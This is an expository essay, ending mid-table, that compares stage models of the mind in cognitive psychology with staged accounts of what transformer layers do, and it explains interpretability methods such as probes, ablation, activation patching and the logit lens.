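# Stage models in cognitive psychology, their critics, and what they imply for interpreting AI systems

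## Stage diagrams in psychology and layers in a transformer

In cognitive psychology, a stage model explains a mental ability as distinct steps that follow one another in time. In such a model, someone reading a word aloud takes in the letters, then finds the word in memory, then works out how to pronounce it. Psychologists usually draw these models as box-and-arrow diagrams, in which boxes stand for components of the mind and arrows for the paths information takes between them. These diagrams dominated the field from the 1960s into the 1980s. Psychologists then weakened or abandoned much of this approach in response to evidence that mental processes overlap in time, spread across many parts of the brain and feed back on one another, though defenders of stage models kept part of it.

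Researchers have since drawn a similar picture of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a long stack of layers, and some researchers sort those layers into a few successive stages. The comparison matters in practice because people who examine AI systems for dangerous dispositions, such as deception or hidden aims, sometimes look inside the model and have to decide where to look.

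### The mind as an information processor

Box-and-arrow models belong to the information-processing approach, which treats thinking as something like a computer program. Information comes in through the senses, operations select, transform, store and compare it, and behaviour comes out. Palmer and Kimchi (1986), in *The Information Processing Approach to Cognition*, tried to state what psychologists using this approach took for granted, and listed five assumptions. First, a mental event consists of an input, an operation on that input, and an output. Second, any complex event breaks down into simpler events of the same form, plus the order in which information flows among them. Third, the outputs that flow into an operation must contain all the information it needs. Fourth, each operation takes some time to produce a result after its input becomes available. Fifth, states of the brain hold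 the information, and changes in those states carry out the operations.

Psychologists produce these diagrams by breaking events down into smaller ones. Memory can start as a single box, which a psychologist replaces with three. The psychologist then divides the box for short-term memory into a control process and separate stores for words and images. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle objected in 1949 that explaining mental processes by further mental processes never comes to an end. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, replies that each new box must do something simpler than the box it came from, until the last ones are simple enough for a physical law to explain.

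Palmer and Kimchi acknowledged that a diagram is incomplete until the theorist states which outputs each box gives for which inputs, and that theorists often leave this out. They avoided the word "flowchart" because in computer science a flowchart shows control passing from one instruction to the next in a serial machine. They had in mind something closer to a time-lapse photograph of many components at work. So although particular models assumed steps that run strictly one at a time, the general approach did not require this.

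### Two box-and-arrow models

The best-known example is Atkinson and Shiffrin's *Human Memory* (1968), which divided memory into three stores. For several hundred milliseconds, a sensory register holds an accurate image of what the eyes have just seen. A selection from it enters the short-term store, or working memory, where verbal material fades within about 15 to 30 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing it. While it is there, some of it also enters the long-term store, which keeps it more or less permanently. Atkinson and Shiffrin used "transfer" to mean copying, so the original stays in its store and decays at that store's rate. Some arrows also run backwards. For example, to name a letter in the sensory register, a person matches it against the long-term store, and the name then enters the short-term store.

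Atkinson and Shiffrin cited Brenda Milner's patients, who had surgical damage around the hippocampus, as their most convincing evidence for separate memory stores. These patients could hold on to a few items by repeating them but seemed largely unable to add anything new to long-term memory.

Textbooks made Atkinson and Shiffrin's memory model more rigid than it was. Wixted (2023), in *Atkinson and Shiffrin's (1968) influential model overshadowed their contemporary theory*, admits that he taught the simplified version until he read the original. In the textbook diagram, information reaches the long-term store only through the short-term store. Atkinson and Shiffrin had drawn a dashed line for a possible direct route from the sensory register to the long-term store, and had presented their model as a framework for building more specific ones. Finley (2025), in *Expanded taxonomies of human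 memory*, still uses the three-part structure of sensory, short-term and long-term memory, with working memory in the middle and its estimated capacity reduced from about seven chunks of information to about four.

The boxes in that model are places that hold information, and several can be active at once. In models of simple decisions, the boxes are steps in time. In one such task, a person sees a number on a screen and must press one key if it is larger than 45 and another if it is smaller. Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, described this task as three consecutive stages: the person perceives the number, decides by accumulating noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, and responds. *A response-locking protocol to boost sensitivity for fMRI-based neurochronometry* includes an older diagram of this kind, with four boxes for sensory processing, perceptual identification,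 response selection and response execution. Its arrows show only the order of the steps, so a reader cannot infer from them when each step starts and stops.

Psychologists still use the three-part sequence. Weindel, Borst and van Maanen (2025), in *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram*, treat encoding the stimulus, weighing the evidence and starting a response as the minimal set of steps researchers seem to agree on. They recorded scalp electrical activity while 26 people judged which of two patches had the higher contrast, and found that five successive events accounted for the recordings. They linked two events to visual encoding and the other three to orienting attention, deciding and moving.

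### Why the diagrams appealed

Behaviourists, who led academic psychology before the 1960s, wanted theories that mentioned only stimuli and responses, since nobody could observe anything in between. Box-and-arrow models brought hidden processes back and still gave experimenters something to measure, often response time.

The idea of mental stages predates the computer and was already in use in the 1860s, when the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders compared how long people took on tasks that he thought differed by one mental step. Crump (2021), in *Information Processing*, gives an example. If a person takes 150 milliseconds to press a button when any light appears, and 170 milliseconds when they must press only for a light of one colour, then identifying the light takes 20 milliseconds. Crump notes that the subtraction works only if the steps run one after another.

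A century later, Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, asked people to memorise a short sequence of symbols and then judge whether a test symbol belonged to it. The average reaction time grew in a straight line with the length of the sequence:

RT = a + b·n

Here n is the number of symbols in memory, b is the extra time for each one, and a covers everything else, such as seeing the test symbol and pressing the key. Sternberg inferred from the straight line and its slope that people compare the test symbol with the memorised ones one at a time, at 25 to 30 symbols per second, or roughly 33 to 40 milliseconds each. If people could check all the symbols at once, without slowing down as the number grew, the line would have been flat. Nobody in the experiment could have reported this process.

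Sigman and Dehaene ran the same sort of test on their stages, using the spread of reaction times as well as the average. Their model predicted that only the decision would add much variability from trial to trial. Asking people to tap twice instead of once, a change to the response, lengthened the average reaction time by 249 milliseconds and left the standard deviation almost unchanged. Choosing numbers closer to 45, which makes the decision harder, added only 41 milliseconds to the average but raised the standard deviation by 19 milliseconds. A vaguer theory of "thinking about numbers" would not have predicted this pattern.

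### One prompt through a transformer

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that computer scientists have built language models they do not understand. Cognitive scientists have long experience of studying systems they do not understand. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, liken the recent turn towards models' internal workings to psychology's break with behaviourism. The analogy is limited because a researcher who has a model's files can inspect or change any number in it, while nobody can record and rewrite the state of every neuron in a living brain.

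Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. "Are" would be a good continuation because it agrees with the subject, "keys", whereas "is" would agree with "cabinet".

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, here one for each word. It then looks up an embedding for each token. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that the model learned in training, and it is often several thousand numbers long. At this point the vector for "cabinet" contains no information about the keys. The five vectors then go through the layers in order. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 12 layers, and GPT-3 (2020) has 96.

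Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For position i it computes a weight a_ij for that position and for every earlier one, and adds up what those positions have to offer in proportion to the weights:

output_i = Σ a_ij v_j, summed over all j up to i

Here v_j is a vector that the layer computes from position j, and the weights for each i sum to 1. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own weights. Attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information from one position to another, so without it the fact that "keys" is plural could not reach the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

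The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. For example, attention might bring the information that the subject is plural to the last position. If a verb is due next, an MLP there might use that information to increase support for "are".

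Neither part replaces the vectors that it reads. The network adds each part's output to what was already there. Write h for the vectors that enter a layer and g(h) for everything that the attention and the MLP together contribute, and the whole layer is

f(h) = h + g(h)

The residual stream is the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. It is named after the residual, g(h), which is a layer's output minus its input.

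The added h changes what a layer has to do. Without it, each layer would receive only the product of the layer before, as on Donders's assembly line, and would have to rebuild anything that later layers might need. With it, information stays in the stream by default. A layer that contributes nothing, so that g(h) = 0, passes its input on untouched. Writing h₀ for the embeddings and h₁, h₂, h₃ for the stream after each of three layers, the formula unrolls to

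h₃ = h₀ + g₁(h₀) + g₂(h₁) + g₃(h₂)

The final state is a sum that includes a term from each layer. Layer 3 can use what layer 1 wrote even if layer 2 did not use it, and layer 1 can affect the output directly. But the terms are not independent, because what layer 3 adds depends on h₂, which already includes what layers 1 and 2 added. A later layer can also cancel something in the stream by adding its negative.

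After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z_token) / Σ exp(z), summed over the whole vocabulary

If "are" has the highest score and the software picks it, the software adds "are" to the end of the prompt and the model predicts the next token.

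### Four ways of looking inside

The same prompt, paired with "The key to the cabinet", can introduce the methods researchers use to find out which layers do what.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. For example, a researcher could collect thousands of sentences, save the activation vector at the last position after layer 10, and train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. Davies and Khakzar give the example of a probe that takes the vectors for "The cat meows for dinner" and labels each word as a determiner, noun, verb or preposition. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the vectors contain the property in a form the probe can extract, but this doesn't show that the model uses the property. Davies and Khakzar also warn that a powerful enough probe can learn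 the task itself, so that its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model.

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. In the notation above, ablating a whole layer means setting g(h) to zero, which leaves f(h) = h. Researchers can also ablate a single attention head. They often replace the component's output with its average over many texts instead of zero, because zero may give later layers an input unlike any in training. If the probability of "are" then falls relative to "is", the component had some effect on the choice of verb.

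In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, the researcher saves the activations from a run on "The keys to the cabinet", then runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", overwrites the vector at one layer and position with the corresponding saved one, and lets the computation continue. If the prediction shifts from "is" towards "are", that vector carried information that later layers use to predict the verb. The results at the two ends of the network are known in advance. The prompts differ only in their second word, so swapping its embedding turns one run into the other, and after the last layer only a swap at the final position can affect the prediction. Patching every layer in between shows where the information about number moves from the second word to the final position.

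The logit lens reads a next-token prediction from an intermediate layer. For example, a researcher can take the residual stream after layer 10 and apply the model's final scoring step, skipping the layers in between. This is reasonable because each layer adds its output to its input h, so every layer writes into the same stream that the scoring step reads. The result might show "is" ahead after layer 10 and "are" ahead after layer 20. An unintelligible result is harder to interpret, because an early layer may hold useful information in a form that only later layers can convert into a choice of word.

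Does a short series of stages describe what a transformer's layers do any better than it described the mind? Would such a description mislead the people who examine these models for safety?

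## What calling something a stage commits one to

Psychologists mean different things when they call part of a task a stage, and so do people who study transformers. The word can carry up to five claims. For two steps, A and B, they are:

- Order: A starts before B.
- Completion: the steps never overlap, so whichever starts first finishes before the other starts.
- Specialisation: A and B have different functions.
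- One-way flow: information passes from A to B and never back.
- Generality: every input goes through the same steps in the same arrangement.

All five hold in a strong stage model. Suppose two editors, Ruth and Omar, prepare articles for a newspaper. For every article, Ruth checks the facts, and when she has finished, Omar corrects the grammar and sends the article to print.

Now suppose Ruth and Omar work so that none of the claims holds. They open each article at the same moment, both check everything, each sees and responds to the other's changes, and short articles go to only one of them. Each of the following changes makes one claim true and leaves the other four false. If Ruth always starts ten minutes before Omar, order holds. If whoever opens an article first finishes before the other opens it, completion holds, but order and one-way flow still fail because either of them may go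 first. If Ruth checks only facts and Omar only grammar, specialisation holds. If Omar sees Ruth's changes but she can't see his, one-way flow holds. If short articles also go to both of them, generality holds.

Order and completion are the hardest to distinguish, because when two steps don't overlap, one of them must come first, though completion doesn't specify which. If a step starts at time s and finishes at time f, order means that s_A < s_B, while completion means that either f_A ≤ s_B or f_B ≤ s_A.

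### Which of the claims psychologists make

Experiments on people can also separate the claim that processes are specialised from the claim that they occur in order. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, describes a 1992 study by Allen Osman and colleagues in which a letter or digit appeared on the left or right. Its position told people which hand to use, and its category told them whether to respond at all. The experimenters used electrical activity over the part of the brain that controls the hands to estimate when people had made each decision. An awkward pairing of positions with hands delayed the choice of hand by 121 milliseconds and the decision whether to respond by about 3. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart delayed the decision whether to respond by 43 milliseconds and the choice of hand by 2.5. Each manipulation therefore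 affected one process and left the other almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the two have different functions. Other features of the data indicated that they ran in parallel, so the processes were specialised but not ordered. Sternberg cautions, however, that with six participants, the true effect behind the 2.5-millisecond estimate could have been as large as 15 milliseconds.

Sternberg pairs it with a 1995 study by Fren Smulders and colleagues, who divided each trial into two intervals at the moment when brain activity began to favour one hand. A less legible digit lengthened the first interval by 34 milliseconds and the second by 1. Requiring three keystrokes instead of one lengthened the second by 21 milliseconds and the first by 4. The intervals are consecutive by definition, because the experimenters chose where to divide the trial, but they discovered that different things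 affect each one.

Psychologists disagree more about completion than about order. Meyer, Osman and colleagues (1988), in *Modern Mental Chronometry*, a review of research on the timing of mental processes, describe how completion can fail. Steps may overlap, so that a person starts preparing a response before they have finished evaluating the stimulus, and information may pass between the overlapping steps in separate packets or as a steady stream. In Jeff Miller's 1982 model, the evaluating process sends one packet for each basic feature of the stimulus, so colour might arrive before shape. In James McClelland's 1979 cascade model, activation flows continuously, so each component is always passing on partial results. Such processing is called cascaded. Both models keep a form of order, because evaluation has to begin before preparation has anything to work with.

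In *Methods for modular modelling*, Coltheart (2011) holds that cascaded models are by definition not stage models, because he treats completion as part of what "stage" means. A psychologist who requires only that the processes be ordered could call the same models staged, and would then disagree with Coltheart only about the word, not about how the mind works.

### Processes and processors

Whether stages require one-way flow caused a longer dispute. In *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, Sternberg (2013) objects to the claim, made by both Donald Broadbent and Max Coltheart, that a process organised in stages cannot involve feedback. They pictured a stage model as a pipeline, a row of devices through which information travels from the senses to the muscles. Sternberg replies that they confused two kinds of diagram. In a flow chart, the boxes are processes, which are operations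 that take time, and an arrow means "and then". In a block diagram, the boxes are processors, the parts of a system that carry out the operations, and an arrow means that information travels from one part to another.

Suppose Ruth checks an article's facts and passes it to Omar, who corrects the grammar. While doing so, he notices a doubtful date and sends the article back, and Ruth checks it again. A flow chart of this work has three boxes in a row: fact check, grammar check, second fact check. A block diagram has two boxes, one for each editor, with arrows in both directions. The work went through three successive steps, each complete before the next began, even though information flowed backwards from Omar to Ruth.

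In Sternberg's own example, a reader may revise their first perception of a letter in light of the letters around it. The revision is a later stage, but it can use the same letter-perception processor as the first attempt. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) describes a similar case with a badly printed word. In stage A, the reader forms a first interpretation from a sample of letter features and word shape. In stage B, the reader repeats the process with a new sample, guided by the first interpretation. The flow chart of stages has two boxes, but the block diagram of processors might have only one, with an arrow running from its output back to its input.

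Sternberg is right that a sequence of steps doesn't settle which parts of the mind carry them out, or whether a part can work twice. But Broadbent and Coltheart had some excuse, because many famous diagrams, including Atkinson and Shiffrin's three memory stores, do show parts of the mind and not steps in time. Sternberg's examples also fit his definition poorly. In 2013 he defined stages as successive and "functionally distinct", yet the two stages in reading a badly printed word do much the same job. When someone looks for a target by checking one item after another, he counts each comparison as a stage, though all the comparisons have the same function. In practice he sometimes requires order and completion but not distinct functions.

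Even psychologists who know the distinction can lose track of it. Kersten (2016), in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*, gives an example from research on how people notice that something in a scene has changed. Michael Tovey and Chris Herdman had divided the task into pre-processing, feature extraction and identification. They varied the size of the change, the number of items and whether the items were upright or inverted, among other things. The results suggested to them that the size of the change affected both feature extraction and identification. To explain this, they added a "gating mechanism", which passes large changes to feature extraction and holds back small ones to be verified at identification.

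Kersten objects that a stage is a stretch of time during which something happens, and only a processor can redirect information. Tovey and Herdman's diagram placed the size of the change between two boxes, so its arrows no longer meant "and then", and the flow chart had become a block diagram. Kersten allows that the model may be correct. It could also be redrawn as a proper flow chart with a fork, in which people go on to one operation after a large change and to another after a small one. Kersten doesn't mention that the redrawn model would be less general, because large and small changes would take different routes.

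Kersten adds that three processes can run on three processors, on one, or on two, with one of the two running two processes. Brain scans alone can't show which arrangement is the real one, because they show processors rather than processes. Henson (2011), replying to Sternberg, argues that scans can reveal the mind's components to the extent that separate processors imply separate processes, which is a demanding condition. *Thinking through the implications of neural reuse for the additive factors method* cites a review of 95 tasks in nine areas of cognition, which found 78 brain regions active, as part of the evidence that single regions serve many purposes.

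The same paper also argues that this kind of reuse undermines one reason for expecting mental steps to run one at a time. A step may have to wait because it needs the result of an earlier one, as when a person must collect their groceries before taking them home. It may also have to wait because a single processor with limited capacity does both steps, as when someone baking with one hand must crack the eggs before whisking them. According to the paper, the second explanation loses its basis if no region is dedicated to a single operation. This doesn't follow, because the baker's hand can do only one thing at a time however many other jobs it has. A brain region shared by many operations might make steps wait more than a dedicated one would.

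### What is built into a transformer and what is not

The name "layer 10" can refer to a processor, meaning the set of numbers the model learned for that layer, or to a process, meaning the computation the software performs with those numbers. Confusing the two usually does no harm, because each layer runs once as the model processes a prompt, so a flow chart of the processes would have the same boxes and arrows as a block diagram of the processors. The diagrams differ when the model runs its layers again to produce the next token, and in models that send the text through the same layers several times in a loop.

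Engineers fix the order of the layers when they design the network. Layer 11 takes layer 10's finished output as its input and sends nothing back to layer 10 during the same forward pass. So order, completion and one-way flow hold between layers even in an untrained network with random weights. The order of the layers is therefore not evidence of what a model has learned, just as nobody needed an experiment to establish that one of Smulders's intervals followed the other.

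The design does not determine which layers carry out a function, such as working out that "keys" is the subject of a sentence. The order of functions is also open. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, swapped neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 models and four models from another family, Pythia. Swapping the first two layers ruined the predictions, and in Pythia so did swapping the last two. Swaps in the middle of the network did little damage, less than deleting a layer. They took this as evidence that some operations can happen in either order, but said that more experiments were needed. If two layers can change places without much harm, the order in which they run is weak evidence about whether one function depends on the other.

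Showing that layers are specialised requires evidence of what they are for, as well as evidence that they differ. *CAST* (2025) estimated how each layer of GPT-2 transforms its input and calculated six measures of the result. One of them, effective rank, roughly counts the independent directions the transformation uses. It was high in early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, so the paper divides the network into three functional phases. But it took the roles it assigned to the layers from earlier research. Its own measurements show that the middle layers transform their input differently from the others, but not what the difference accomplishes.

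For functions, completion means that the model finishes one within some range of layers before it begins the next. Lad and colleagues, who propose four stages, do not claim this. They warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that more than one stage can occur at once. They also do not claim generality in the sense used here. They call their stages "universal" because they found similar patterns across models of different sizes and designs, but they describe those patterns as averages and expect some kinds of token, such as those that call for a remembered fact, to deviate from them. Their use of "universal" therefore does not support an auditor's assumption that the stages are the same for every prompt. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version of their paper, still presents the account as a hypothesis.

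Generality is also hard to test, since a layer may behave differently on two inputs while doing the same job on both. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) gave a model sequences of numbers that ranged from constant to chaotic and mapped which tokens attended to which. At layer 1 the maps looked fairly similar for all the sequences. By layer 12 they differed much more, and those for chaotic sequences had broken up into local clusters. The paper presents these as two snapshots and does not infer a general point of transition. The difference at layer 12 could mean that the model handles chaotic sequences by another method, or that one method produces different patterns from different inputs. For example, an attention head that finds the subject of a sentence will attend to the second word in one sentence and the ninth in another.

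### Two hard cases

Suppose a 32-layer model works out whether the subject of a sentence is plural in layers 6 to 25, then raises the score of "are" starting at layer 26. The first function is still a stage despite its length, because it finishes before the second begins, so order and completion both hold. But a stage that covers most of the network does little to narrow the search for someone deciding where to look inside the model.

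Separating the stages is harder if the second function begins at layer 24, before the first ends at layer 25. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the first function's twenty layers contributes 5 per cent of it. By the end of layer 23, eighteen of them have run and the function is 90 per cent complete. A researcher who counts 90 per cent as finished will report two successive stages, while one who requires 95 per cent will report an overlap, and both will have described the network correctly. If the two functions instead share all the layers from 6 to 25, there is no boundary between them, even though the functions are distinct. Something like this may be true of factual knowledge. Lad and colleagues cite research that placed it in the MLPs of the middle layers, and later studies suggesting that it can be stored across many layers.

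Conversely, a single layer may serve two functions at once. In layer 12, one attention head might carry the information that "keys" is plural to the end of the prompt while another joins the pieces of a rare name into a single unit. The layer is then not specialised, and because the two functions overlap completely, neither can be a stage that ends before the other begins. Each may still be a distinct process with its own processor if the processor is a head rather than a layer. A researcher could check by ablating the heads separately. If removing the first disrupts the choice of verb but not the name, and removing the second does the reverse, the two functions resemble the decisions in Osman's experiment, where people chose a hand and decided whether to respond at the same time.

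Sometimes no finer division of the layer will separate the two functions, because the same head, or even the same numbers within it, contributes to both. Sternberg's distinction allows two processes to run on one processor, but a diagram with one function per layer can't show this. Ablating the whole layer would disrupt both the verb and the name, and the researcher could easily mistake two functions for one.

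## Staged accounts of what transformer layers do

The best-known early staged account of a transformer took its stages from older language software, which usually worked as a pipeline. One module labelled the parts of speech, the next analysed the grammar, and later modules identified who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same person. In 2019 Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick trained probes on the layers of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Parts of speech became readable in the earliest layers, grammar somewhat later, and meaning and reference later still, so BERT's layers seemed to follow the order of the old pipeline.

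BERT's layers followed that order only on average. Information about meaning was spread across much of the network, and on some sentences BERT seemed to revise an early decision about a word after deriving more abstract information. In 2022 Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not establish a clean separation into surface, syntactic and semantic layers. When their probes also accounted for a token's position in the sentence, they found stronger patterns than those tied to layer depth.

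### Four stages from tokens to a prediction

GPT-2 and its successors predict the next token, and most accounts of their layers describe progress towards that prediction instead of levels of grammar. Lad and colleagues propose the most detailed account, which has four stages. They studied 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), mostly using a million tokens of varied text. Deleting or swapping layers did the most harm near the start and end of the network, so they looked for different functions at different depths.

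Lad's team call the first stage detokenization. Tokenizers often split rarer words, so a model may receive "Libertarian" as "Liber" and "tarian", and neither piece means much alone. The team propose that early layers combine such pieces into vectors for whole words and names. Layers that do this should attend to nearby tokens, so the team measured how much attention each position gives to the 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens before it. They found that early layers favour close neighbours most. They also found individual heads that seem to join the pieces. In Pythia 2.8B, when the last four tokens of a text made up one word, such as "circumnavigate", one head in layer 2 attended from the last piece most strongly to the first. It didn't show this pattern in texts that didn't end in such a word.

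Later work has looked at this stage more closely. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined the learned weights of GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model on any text. They split the score that decides how much position i attends to position j into six terms. One depends, apart from scaling, only on which tokens are at the two positions:

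e_i W e_jᵀ

Here e_i and e_j are the tokens' embeddings and W is a matrix specific to the attention head. In two of the twelve heads, "iens" scores highest with "sap", as in "sapiens". Other terms favour close positions whatever the text. But the heads differ greatly in how well their scores distinguish real pairs from other pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best head reached 0.88 and the worst only 0.29. Only some of the layer's heads therefore seem to do the joining. This joining is also hard to reconcile with Lad and colleagues' view that the first layer extends the embedding and depends only on the current token.

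In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching on Llama2-7B and traced the joining of word pieces into English words to Layer 1. Attention in that layer carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, through the pieces in between if necessary, and the MLP then combines the signal with the last piece's vector. In that model, at least, this stage takes about one layer and has two steps.

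In the second stage, feature engineering, the middle layers build up a description of what each token means in its context. Here the signature is probe accuracy. Lad and colleagues took pairs of sentences that shared a word, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank", and trained a probe at each layer to judge whether the word meant the same thing in both. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. Meanwhile the logit lens showed little progress towards a next token. They measured this with the entropy of the lens's prediction:

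H = −Σ p(token) log p(token)

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. It stayed high in these layers, so a probe can identify which kind of bank the text is about well before the model's next-word prediction narrows.

From about the midpoint, entropy and the distance between the lens's prediction and the model's final one both fall steadily. The paper measures this distance as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is Σ p log(p/q) and equals zero when they are the same. The paper calls this third stage prediction ensembling, on the view that many components each push the prediction towards plausible next tokens.

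This stage is identified by counting certain kinds of neurons. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, and comparing that vector with the model's stored vector for each token gives the neuron's effect on every logit. A neuron that strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and hardly affects the rest counts as a prediction neuron, while one that strongly lowers a few is a suppression neuron. In all 16 models, prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint, and they are densest at about 85 per cent of the model's depth.

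To test whether prediction neurons work as an ensemble, Lad and colleagues trained probes on the activity of 32 of them to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons did better than any single neuron, and occasionally better than the model's own top prediction. This is weaker evidence for an ensemble than it sounds, because combining several noisy indicators usually works better than using the best one alone, whether or not the model itself combines them.

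In roughly the last tenth of the network, prediction neurons become less common, suppression neurons outnumber them, and the MLPs' outputs grow. The paper infers a fourth stage, residual sharpening, which removes unlikely candidates. In one experiment, running a block of five layers twice lowered the entropy of the final prediction when the block came from the second half of the network, as one would expect if those layers sharpen the prediction.

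In the conference version of the paper, Lad and colleagues renamed this stage residual calibration. Calibration brings a model's confidence into line with its accuracy, which could mean lowering it, whereas sharpening always raises it. Evidence from Joshi et al. (2025) favours the new name. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they found a late phase in which models adjust their confidence after settling on an answer.

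Each of the four stages is identified by a different kind of measurement, and a boundary is a region where one measurement falls while another rises, which helps explain why the boundaries are fuzzy. The signatures also vary in size between models. Prediction and suppression neurons were five to eight times as dense in the best-performing models of Microsoft's Phi family as in GPT-2.

### A division based on one very long vector

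Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, use a single event to mark the boundaries between stages. Many models place the same marker token at the start of every prompt. In the middle layers, many attention heads give most of their attention to this marker, which researchers call an attention sink, although it contains no information about the text. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when no token is useful to it. Putting the weight on the marker does little harm because the marker passes on close to zero to the other positions.

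In the same layers, the marker's own vector in the residual stream becomes a thousand or more times as long as the others. This has a mathematical consequence. Suppose someone stacks the vectors from every position into a matrix and asks what share of their total squared length, p₁, lies along the single most important direction. If M is the squared length of the marker's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the paper's theorem implies that

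p₁ ≥ M / (M + R)

If a marker has length 1,000 and a hundred other vectors each have length 1, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 100, so p₁ is at least 0.9999. Almost everything lies along one direction, and the paper calls this compression.

The paper derives three phases from this: mix, compress and refine. In the mixing phase, which covers the first 20 per cent of the layers, or only the first layer in some models, heads spread their attention widely and positions exchange information. Compression begins when the marker's vector suddenly grows, and the sink then prevents most of this exchange until about 85 per cent of the way through the layers. In the refining phase, the ordinary tokens' vectors grow to a similar length, and heads attend to specific positions, such as the current token or the one before it.

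There is good evidence that the long vector causes the other two effects. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the marker. The attention sinks disappeared, and the entropy of the matrix stayed at about 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. But this does not show that the middle layers compress the meaning of the text, because one very long vector lowers the entropy even if every other vector is unchanged.

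In the paper's experiments, probes that answered questions or classified sentences did best in the middle layers, at 25 to 75 per cent of the model's depth, whereas next-token prediction kept improving until the last layer.

### Guesses, reasoning and a workspace

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) proposes only two stages, in which models guess and then refine. The evidence comes from a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the lens's top predictions, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, almost 80 per cent of those early predictions had changed.

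"Guess" may be too strong a word. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction using a layer's contents. If the layer contains almost nothing about the next token, the lens does best by predicting common words, so the guess could come from the lens rather than the model. Gupta and colleagues ran checks on the lens to address this possibility.

They have firmer evidence about tasks with a fixed set of answers, because it doesn't depend on the lens. They used MMLU, where the answer is A, B, C or D, and a task where the answer is "positive" or "negative". They copied the vector at the answer position from a run on the second task into a run on the first. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Beyond a certain layer, usually within the first half of the network, it answered "positive" or "negative". By that point the set of allowed answers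 is apparently fixed, and later layers determine which one the model gives.

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, propose that early layers turn language into concepts, middle layers reason with them and late layers turn the result back into language. They call these stages conceptualization, reasoning and textualization. They gave two models the same questions in English and other languages and compared the vectors at the last position. In the middle layers, the vectors for one question in two languages became more alike, while those for different questions in one language became less alike. Near the output, both trends reversed. This is good evidence that the middle layers represent a question in much the same way whatever its language, but it doesn't show that those layers reason about the question.

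They also divide the reasoning layers into active and idle ones, and call a layer idle if its output is very similar to its input. In one model, layers 23 to 28 had a cosine similarity above 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) That threshold is less strict than it looks. If g(h), the vector that a layer adds, is at right angles to its input h, then

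cos = 1 / √(1 + r²)

where r is the length of g(h) divided by the length of h. A similarity of 0.95 gives r ≈ 0.33, so a layer just above the threshold could add a vector almost a third as long as its input. That is a lot for an idle layer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) divides the layers of Anthropic's Claude models into sensory, workspace and motor regions. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to a layer's activations would alter the words the model produces from then on, averaged over a thousand prompts. In the first third of the layers, the lens shows little intelligible content. From about layer 38, it shows concepts that persist from token to token. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output. From about layer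 92, shortly before the end, it mostly shows the next token.

The researchers acknowledge that the early region could look blank because the lens fails there, so they also ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from around layer 38 they jumped to one country or the other. Something does change at that depth, though the paper reports a more gradual transition in some models.

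### Whether the accounts describe the same divisions

All five accounts include the claim that stages occur in order, and a transformer's design makes information flow one way between its layers. The accounts differ on the other three claims and on where the boundaries between stages fall.

| Stages | Boundaries, by depth | Completion | Specialisation | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling, residual sharpening | After the first few layers; about 50%; about 90% | No: stages can share a layer | Yes | On average only |
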